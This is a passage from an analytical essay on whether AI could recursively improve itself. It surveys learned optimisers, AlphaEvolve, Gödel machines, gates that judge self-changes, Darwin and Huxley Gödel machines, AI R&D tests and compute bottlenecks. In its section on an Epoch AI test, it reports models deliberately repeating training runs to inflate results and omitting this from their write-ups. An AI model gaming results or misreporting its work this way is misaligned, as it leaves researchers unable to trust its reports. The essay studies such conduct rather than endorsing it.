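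Some earlier searches looked less impressive after other researchers checked them. Neural architecture search looks for the layout of a network rather than the rule that trains it. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one network propose layouts for others. They trained 12,800 of the proposed networks on small pictures, using hundreds of GPUs, and the best rivalled networks designed by human experts.

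Two years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that choosing layouts at random did about as well as several leading search methods. People had selected the parts each search could use, and had selected them so well that most combinations worked. A layout found on small pictures often did well on larger ones, so the results were somewhat general, and the searches needed no feedback except accuracy on stored pictures. But a search was hardly worth running if random choice would have done nearly as well.

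*EVOM* (2026) is a newer version in which a language model proposes network layouts for reinforcement-learning agents by editing and combining the layouts that have done best so far. Each proposal gets a short training run with PPO, which is also a human-designed rule. The most promising ones get a full run at the end. The proposals may be better than random ones, but all the feedback still comes from training agents in the environment.

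VeLO, the learned optimiser that took 4,000 months of computing on a Google chip, was an attempt at a more general rule, one that could train any network without anyone adjusting its settings. For about four weeks, between 1,000 and 4,000 chips trained many kinds of network from start to finish, using slightly different versions of the rule (*VeLO*, 2022). On 83 test problems, each small enough for one chip to finish within an hour, VeLO beat all 15 human-designed optimisers whose step sizes the researchers had tuned. On more than 85% of the problems, one run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with a more thoroughly tuned rival.

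VeLO did worse on problems unlike those in its training. It performed worse than ordinary methods on networks with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues then tested VeLO on four standard problems: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs and predicting the properties of molecules. They compared it with five human-designed optimisers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss only on the molecule problem. Adam was the fastest to reach the target training loss on all four.

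VeLO's performance also depended on a setting that the user must supply in advance, the number of steps in the run. When Rezk and colleagues set it to three quarters of the true number, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. With the full number, the reverse happened.

VeLO did better on data that the networks had not trained on, where it was the fastest of the six optimisers in wall-clock time. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly an accident. Several of the networks get worse on new data if they fit their training data too closely, so an optimiser that fits the training data less well can do better on new data.

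They conclude that the results call into question whether training VeLO was worthwhile. If VeLO halved the computing for every run, it would take about six million of the hour-long runs on which it did best to save as much computing as its training used.

### Cheaper searches that leave more to people

Later researchers reduced the computation needed for the search, partly by searching for something simpler. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimiser that took 24 GPU-hours to find. The researchers trained its two parts separately. One sets the step size over the course of a run, and the other sets the update for each weight. But the step-size part did not generalise to large networks, so Moudgil and colleagues dropped it from Celo2, the rule they found in 4.5 GPU-hours, and left the user to choose the step size. They also rescaled the rule's output so that it couldn't produce steps of very different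 sizes, and combined it with techniques from the best human-designed optimisers.

Celo2 trained language models better than VeLO and a tuned version of AdamW did. It also matched AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO did badly. Celo2 is more general than VeLO, but it leaves more of the work to people.

By a rough calculation, training a language model of the largest size tested takes about 200 GPU-hours. If the rule saved 2 or 3% of that, a single run would make up for the 4.5 hours. The rule may well save that much for somebody who would otherwise use AdamW. But Celo2 was only about as good as Muon, a recent human-designed optimiser, so somebody who already uses Muon would save little or nothing.

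The method of search also affects the cost. Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of finding rules for reinforcement learning.

| Method | New trials in the environment | Time to find a rule | Ability to handle complicated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network to act as the rule | Many | Slow | Best |
| Train a second network of the same size to imitate it | None extra | Slow | Good |
| Train a smaller network to imitate it | None extra | Medium | Good |
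| Fit a formula to it | None extra | Medium to slow | Poor |
| Ask a language model for rules | Few | Fast | Medium |

The three middle methods start from a network already found by the first method, so they look a little more efficient than they are. Imitation was still sometimes worthwhile, because the copy occasionally worked better than the original on new tasks.

In one comparison, the language model's rules performed worst on the tasks used in the search and best on unfamiliar ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to how little the rules differed from PPO, the language model's starting point. PPO already worked on a wide range of tasks, and the small changes preserved that. The search took little compute and produced a general result largely because people had already done most of the design.

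### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

One search system has sped up part of the training of the language model it uses. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini model to propose changes to programs. It scores each new program automatically and builds on the best ones. A blog post called *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two of its results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. It also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavily used calculation on a chip, and AlphaEvolve made this one 23% faster.

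This closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI that finds a better memory algorithm and installs it in itself. Gemini helped write code that sped up Gemini's own training. But Google DeepMind put the saving in total training time at only about 1%. That implies this kernel accounted for about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. To keep gaining, the system would have to improve one part of the training process after another.

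The search probably paid for itself immediately. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is $1 million, and later runs can use the same kernel. But the kernel is not general at all, because it speeds up one calculation and doesn't change the learning rule. AlphaEvolve's method is much more general, since it can work on any problem where a computer can score the answers.

A kernel is much easier to score than a learning rule, because a computer can compare its output with the old kernel's and time both on the chip. People also decided what AlphaEvolve should optimise and wrote the tests, which it could not change.

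## How a system could tell that a change to itself is an improvement

AlphaEvolve could check that its new kernel was better because people had given it a test. A system that changes how it learns or works needs a test too. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, considers verification the main obstacle and calls it "the real gap" (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). If an AI can't check whether its last change was good, its self-improvement may stall after one round. The system could try to prove that a change helps, apply a test that works for any program, or measure how well the change works on sample tasks.

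### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only when it has proved that the change is an improvement. The program starts with two parts that run side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the machine. It works from axioms that describe the computer, the machine's starting code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, so time spent on a fruitless search lowers it.

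The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of some code that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that code. The machine runs the code only if the proof ends with a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on as before

The new code can replace almost any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. It can even replace the utility function, if the change is better according to the old utility function. So the machine has no protected meta-level in Yudkowsky's sense.

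Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine never accepts a small gain when it could expect to do better by waiting. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that the rewrite has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. Carrying on includes continuing the search, so its expected utility already accounts for every other rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the statement to be proved would be false, and the machine can't prove a false statement from true axioms.

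This theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It also depends on the axioms, which can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world. If they are wrong, the machine might prove that a harmful change will help.

Some useful proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the machine has a long life ahead, the moment it takes to install the change hardly matters. The machine only needs to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

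Most changes to a learning system are not like this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for testing code to an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The tool may confuse a model that learned to work differently, even though it looks certain to help. Proving that it helps would require axioms that determine how the model will behave on future tasks, and nobody knows how to write them. Researchers also had no proof that the transformer would beat older designs, so they trained some transformers and looked at the results.

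The search is also slow, because it starts as a version of Levin search over programs that write proofs. Schmidhuber points out that Hutter's algorithm always keeps its enormous constants, whereas a Gödel machine could remove such constants by rewriting its own searcher. But the original, slow searcher has to find that rewrite first.

Finally, Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A system that requires proof before changing itself will therefore always miss some real improvements. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much about those either. That seems too pessimistic, because people often adopt a change without proof after trying it and finding that it works.

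### No test is right about every program

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that even without requiring proofs, no automatic test can judge every change correctly. The paper calls such a test a gate. A gate receives the current program and a candidate replacement, and it must always finish with a yes or a no. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

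Their main theorem uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect gate exists, and let the current program be one that outputs 0. Its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains a copy of the gate. The candidate asks the gate whether it should replace the current program. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0, and if the answer is no, it outputs 1. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
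3. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and scores 0. The gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1 and scores 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement.
5. The gate always gives one answer or the other, so it makes a mistake either way and is not perfect.

The candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted. The same trick works for any measure of quality that depends only on what programs do, unless every program gets the same score.

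A self-improving system might need only a searcher that finds one improvement in a list of proposals if the list contains any. Moser and colleagues show that such a searcher is impossible too. Suppose the list holds one new candidate followed by copies of the current program. The candidate runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks the candidate and 1 if not. The searcher therefore either picks a candidate that is no improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

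Randomness doesn't help, because a computer could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and turn a gate that is usually right into one that is always right. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

A gate can easily meet half of the requirement. It can avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, or catch every good one by accepting all of them. A Gödel machine with true axioms also never accepts a bad change, but it is more useful than a gate that rejects everything. Under the measure in the theorem, it still misses infinitely many improvements, because proving that one program is better can require proving that the other will run forever, and for many programs that run forever, no such proof exists.

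These are worst-case results, with very little bearing on ordinary changes. The candidate in the proof is built only to contradict the gate, whereas a faster memory routine would have no need to contain a copy of the gate. The theorem allows for a gate that judges 999 out of every 1,000 ordinary changes correctly, and a system can keep improving even if it misses most of its opportunities. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. The theorems also give no reason to prefer human judges. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's judgement, the theorem would apply to people too, and people have been improving computers for eighty years.

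### A score that rises while quality falls

A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the gate tests at most a hundred candidates, runs each for at most a million steps, and counts only what they achieve in that time. It can then try them all and pick one that scores higher than the current program. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0, because the gate takes more than a million steps.

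But the gate is now reliable only for the score within the time limit, which is a proxy for the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which the proxy score rises at every step while the true score falls. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly to count | Never solved | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
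| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. No version tries to deceive the gate. Each change is a real improvement on the measure the gate uses, but that measure doesn't cover the lost ability.

The damage in this example is limited because the gate counts only real successes. The true score can't fall below the proxy score, and after version 3 a higher proxy score would require real progress. That guarantee fails if the test sometimes accepts wrong answers or leaves out the tasks that matter. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally rechecking with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in the table. They leave open how fast quality could fall if a system learned when the rechecks happen.

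*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes tests of methods that automatically adjust the software around a language model, first on one set of tasks and then with a second set added. The changes made by one method, GEPA, produced strong gains on the first set, but on the second they helped only a little or made performance worse.

A different mistake is to confuse luck with progress. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system tests each change separately from the search that proposed it, and all the tests share one limit on the chance of ever accepting a useless change. If the limit is 5%, the first test might use 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. This makes later changes harder to confirm. With that split, the twentieth test would need roughly seven times as much data as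 the first to confirm a gain of the same size. But the guarantee covers only the chosen measure, so the system would accept every step in the table above, given enough data.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that judges changes entirely by measurement. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. Each round has four steps.

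1. The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents that have produced few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent reads the records of its own failures and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt up to 200. It joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

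After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

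Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad change could spoil every later version. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks. With a newer language model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%. So the agents had not just adapted to one set of questions, though all the tasks were programming.

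A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system never changed the model's weights or the rule used to train them, so it improved how the agents used the model but not how the model learned. It also couldn't change how it chose agents from the archive.

### High scorers and good ancestors

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score would also be better at improving itself, since it improves itself by writing code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the score of each agent in a finished run with the best score that any of its descendants reached. It did the same for a similar system, SICA, then introduced a new system that judges agents differently.

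The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to change next by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 24 of 60, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 34 of 60. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which solves more tasks itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B more often, because the pooled success rate is 52.5% for B and 45% for A.

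The table shows how well each system's measure predicted the quality of an agent's descendants, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It also shows the final scores after up to 800 test attempts. The starting scores were 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

| System | Correlation with descendants, SWE-bench | Correlation with descendants, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
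|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

An agent's own score therefore accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its descendants became. This matters a great deal for premise 4, the premise that each gain helps with the next. Even in programming, where doing the task and improving oneself seem to need the same skill, getting better at the task is a poor sign of getting better at self-improvement.

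The new measure predicts better partly because it uses more information. It includes results from some of an agent's descendants, although the researchers left out the branch that contained the best one. An agent's own score is available before it has any descendants. The difference in final scores is also small, at 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%) compared with 32 (53.3%). The reduction in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of the reduction came from a more efficient way of running tests in parallel.

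Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew each agent's true potential as an ancestor could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use no resources. A real system has to estimate this potential by creating and testing descendants. Skill at self-improvement therefore has what Cotra would call a long horizon, and takes more computation to measure than skill at programming.

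### Hyperagents and transfer between domains

Outside programming, there is even less reason to expect the two skills to match. An agent that learns to write better poems doesn't also learn to edit its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits one program into a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program and can also rewrite itself.

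They ran the system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that determine what a simulated four-legged robot gets points for while it learns. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%. The agents practised writing rewards for walking, then were tested on writing one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Their score rose from 0.06 to 0.37, because they usually found rewards that taught the robot to jump rather than just stand tall.

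The next task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, was new to the hyperagents. The meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and was not allowed to change itself. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
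| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. It had learned to record the score of every version, keep notes on what went wrong, and consult them before the next change. These habits are useful in any domain. This is direct evidence that a system can improve how it improves itself while working on some jobs, and then benefit on a very different one, which is close to what premise 4 requires.

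The size of the gain is misleading, however. The original grader scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't grade, so an unknown part of the 62 points came from fixing the format. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank when the meta agent could keep improving itself. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64%, and those that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. An existing human-designed grader scored 67%. When the system started from that grader, with an experienced meta agent, it reached 70%.

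Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language model, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, so the meta agent learned to work more methodically towards goals that people had set and could measure.

### A test set for every domain

To find a general-purpose algorithm, a system has to judge each change by its effect in every domain, including those for which nobody has written a test. Proof and measurement both need an assumption about which problems count. In a Gödel machine, the axioms define a set of possible environments, and the expected utility is an average over them. Schmidhuber allows this set to include every environment that a computer could generate, with less weight on those that take long to compute. This covers all domains in theory, but the weights are still a prior. When a system relies on measurement, the benchmark takes the place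 of this prior, so a change that helps with the benchmark's tasks counts as an improvement even if it makes the system worse at all others.

Performance on a limited set of tasks can sometimes indicate performance on a wider one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that chose between versions of an agent by their performance on a varied set of tasks. Some of the largest gains appeared on a weather-forecasting benchmark, although the set contained nothing about weather. As in the original tasks, the agents had to change a program to improve a numerical score, which is probably why the gains transferred.

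A benchmark can also become harder as the system improves, as in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), where agents that write mathematical proofs rewrote their own code. The share of unseen problems they could solve rose from 12.7% to 45.1% in 15 generations. With a fixed benchmark of 76 problems, the two top scorers solved only 32.0% and 26.6% of the unseen problems, because later changes mostly protected what the agents could already do. Scores on a changing benchmark are not comparable, so the researchers still needed a fixed set of unseen problems to find out which agent was best.

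*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) is the newest attempt to measure generality directly. It generates new tasks for a system to practise on, keeps others for the final test, and uses five levels to measure how far the improvements generalise. All the tasks are games, because a computer can easily produce new games and control their difficulty. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but even the tasks at the highest level are very different from work in a hospital.

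In domains without a verifier, a benchmark might use stored human decisions, as in paper review. But the paper review benchmark measures agreement with the reviewers, who may have been wrong. For jobs like repairing boilers, Davidson's plan relies on a few real-world tests, which would not be enough to rule out serious harm. If a change to the system ruined one repair in twenty, a trial of twenty repairs would still have a 36% chance of showing no failures.

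## AI systems doing AI research, and their need for experiments

The current version of the claim involves many AIs doing research in a data centre, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Davidson, writing for Forethought, describes a "software intelligence explosion" in which AIs first become as good at AI research as a company's human staff. They then improve AI software, using a stock of chips that grows only slowly, until they are superintelligent at AI research. Finally, they design a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

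In this version, the AIs can look for the algorithm by running experiments as well as by thinking, up to the limit of their chips. Training runs on their own hardware count almost entirely as computation, so the plan is compatible with premise 3. But a million AI researchers can't run a thousand times as many experiments as a thousand researchers if both groups have the same chips. The speed of the explosion therefore depends on how far good thinking can replace training runs, and on whether AIs can do this kind of research at all.

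### Two tests of AI researchers

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither of the two models in the main test had seen SDPO.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a language model a single score for a whole answer. With SDPO, the model also gets feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains that the same model then acts as its own teacher. It recalculates the probability of each token with the feedback in its context, and training moves the probabilities it gives without feedback towards these new ones. The model therefore learns both that the answer was wrong and which parts to change.

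Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 GPU-hours each, and no internet access. Each model had to think of an idea, program it, run experiments, analyse the results and try again.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had apparently memorised details | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |
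| Fable 5.1 | Had apparently memorised details | Tried SDPO, then gave it up |
| Fable 5, second test | Had the paper's text | Did not match the original score |

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and left out improvements that violated the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

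Both models also inflated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which would make even a useless method look better by chance, and their own records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A search can favour lucky candidates unintentionally, but these models did so deliberately. If people have to check every result, they lose much of the time that AI researchers would save.

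The newer models are better evidence about the role of experiments. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but dropped it because several of its own experiments went badly. Researchers get little use from a good idea if they can't make it work or tell why it failed.

One important weakness of the test is that it relies on a single invention, SDPO, which people know about because it succeeded. Many human ideas for training methods fail, and a good human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed to match SDPO. The test therefore sets a high standard, although the AIs in Davidson's scenario would have to meet it repeatedly.

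In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering without help and built working experiments, but the papers' original authors, who judged the results, rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

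AIs do better when they have a numerical target they can measure quickly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task, and it measured how much human time the better model saved, not how many experiments it saved.

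Another example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level in the shortest time. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* uses its records to compare human and AI contributions up to early 2026. Deep changes came from people, including the optimiser Muon, which cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Four recent improvements carried a note that AI systems had helped. In a different task, the AI system TTT-Discover wrote a kernel for a biology program, and the kernel ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task thought the AI's strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better". These AIs were refining known ideas, and stronger models have appeared since.

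### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's records of its own models. Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, when it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average log loss per token, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining loss is central to understanding progress in AI. He published the company's figures so that AI developers could use them in shared safety standards.

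OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the one before.

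According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began the company's run of mathematical breakthroughs at about 0.76. If these figures are natural logarithms of perplexity, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki thinks a "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

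The faster fall would be strong evidence that a software intelligence explosion had begun if AI systems doing research had caused it, but the forum writer gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then trained a series of larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

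The shape of the curve fits gw's account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. When the first line is nearly flat, even an ordinary rate of progress afterwards looks like a large multiple of the earlier rate. The post includes two cautions about the measurement, that OpenAI's models divide text into tokens in different ways, which affects the loss per token, and that the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break could be an artefact of measurement, though the post's author doubts this.

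Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss measures prediction one token at a time, so it doesn't capture this difference.

It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. So research can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss, and there was progress even in the flat years before 2026.

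OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much compute went into the experiments behind the fall, so outsiders can't tell whether better thinking replaced experiments or the company ran more of them. For an earlier period, Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It also estimated that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of this compute, less than experiments did.

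METR had better access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up research. But its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could have helped rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Better public data would help but might not settle the question.

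### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the inputs are like cars and drivers, and extra drivers are useless without extra cars. If σ is well above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. A common formula for research progress is

progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

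where K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. Suppose both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.6 | about 36 times |

For any σ below 1, adding labour can increase progress only up to a limit. With σ = 0.5, even a billion AI researchers would not quite double progress.

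Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the mix of compute and researchers changed with the relative price of the two, and got opposite answers from two ways of doing this.

Their baseline model counts all research compute equally and gives a σ of about 2.6. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more compute per researcher, as they would if one could easily replace the other.

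The second model counts experiments close in size to the best models, dividing a company's research compute by the compute needed to train a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that experiments of this size became more expensive, even though chips provided more compute per dollar. Yet the companies didn't respond by using more researchers and fewer such experiments. This gives a σ of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

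The two estimates therefore differ mainly over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. A fixed stock of chips can support a lot of progress if small experiments are good enough, but otherwise thinking can't replace much of the computing power that larger experiments need.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and the companies bought more chips partly because investors gave them more money, which the relative prices don't capture. The data also include no case resembling a hundredfold increase in research labour with no new chips. AI systems doing research might respond to scarce compute in ways that people never had reason to, for example by spending a month of thought on the design of each run.

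### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether improvements show up in small experiments. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold gain.

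Most of the remaining gain depended on scale. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating this to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Many of the other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size.

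Suppose an old method's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, and a new method's is proportional to C^−0.06, with units chosen so that the two tie at C = 1. When the new method uses a thousand times that compute, the old method would need about 4 times as much as the new one to reach the same loss. At a million times, it would need about 16 times as much, and at a billion times, about 63 times as much.

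An AI that tested both methods only at C = 1 would see no reason to switch. If it tested them at several modest sizes, it could notice that one curve is steeper. AI companies already use small runs to forecast the results of larger ones, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, praises loss as a research tool partly because it allows such forecasts (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Forecasting reduces the number of large experiments an AI needs, but the AI would still need the large training run in which the new method would be worth 63 times the compute.

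Some improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. People developed the Muon optimizer on a network that trains in under half an hour, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. But the transformer, perhaps the most important discovery of the period, would have looked much less impressive on small networks.

Davidson considers the case where algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute. He writes that this would halve the returns parameter r, which determines whether progress accelerates, and could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. The figure of one half is only a supposition. He classifies the problem as a shortage of compute, but his more confident conclusions are about data.

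### Davidson on data

Davidson separates the need for experiments from the need for data. Researchers may need more and more experiments, but they can use the same data in each one, so a data centre full of AI researchers doesn't need more and more data. Software improvements also often achieve the same ability with less data. His two main worries are the quality of the data and what happens when AIs invent something new.

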